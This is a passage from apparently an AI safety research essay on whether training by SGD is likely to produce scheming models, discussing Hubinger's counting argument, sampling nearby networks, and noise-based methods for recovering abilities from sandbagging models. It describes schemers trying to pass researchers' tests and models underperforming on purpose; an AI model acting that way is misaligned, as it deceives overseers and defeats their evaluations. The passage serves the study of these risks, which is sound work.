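Hubinger's version also assumes that SGD picks networks roughly in proportion to their share of the posterior. At standard initialisation scales, Peleg and Hein found clear differences between SGD and the posterior even in average accuracy. SGD's own bias could make schemers more or less likely than they are under the posterior. Advanced systems go through several stages of training, so by the time one is capable of scheming, the relevant base distribution may be networks near its current weights rather than random networks.

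Those nearby networks are much easier to sample, and researchers could look for schemers among them, but a schemer would try to pass their tests. Random noise might help. Gan and Isola discuss earlier work that used noise to recover abilities in models that sandbag (underperform on purpose). They argue that sandbagging doesn't explain their own gains, because RandOpt also improved a base model whose public training data and methods show no deliberate sandbagging.
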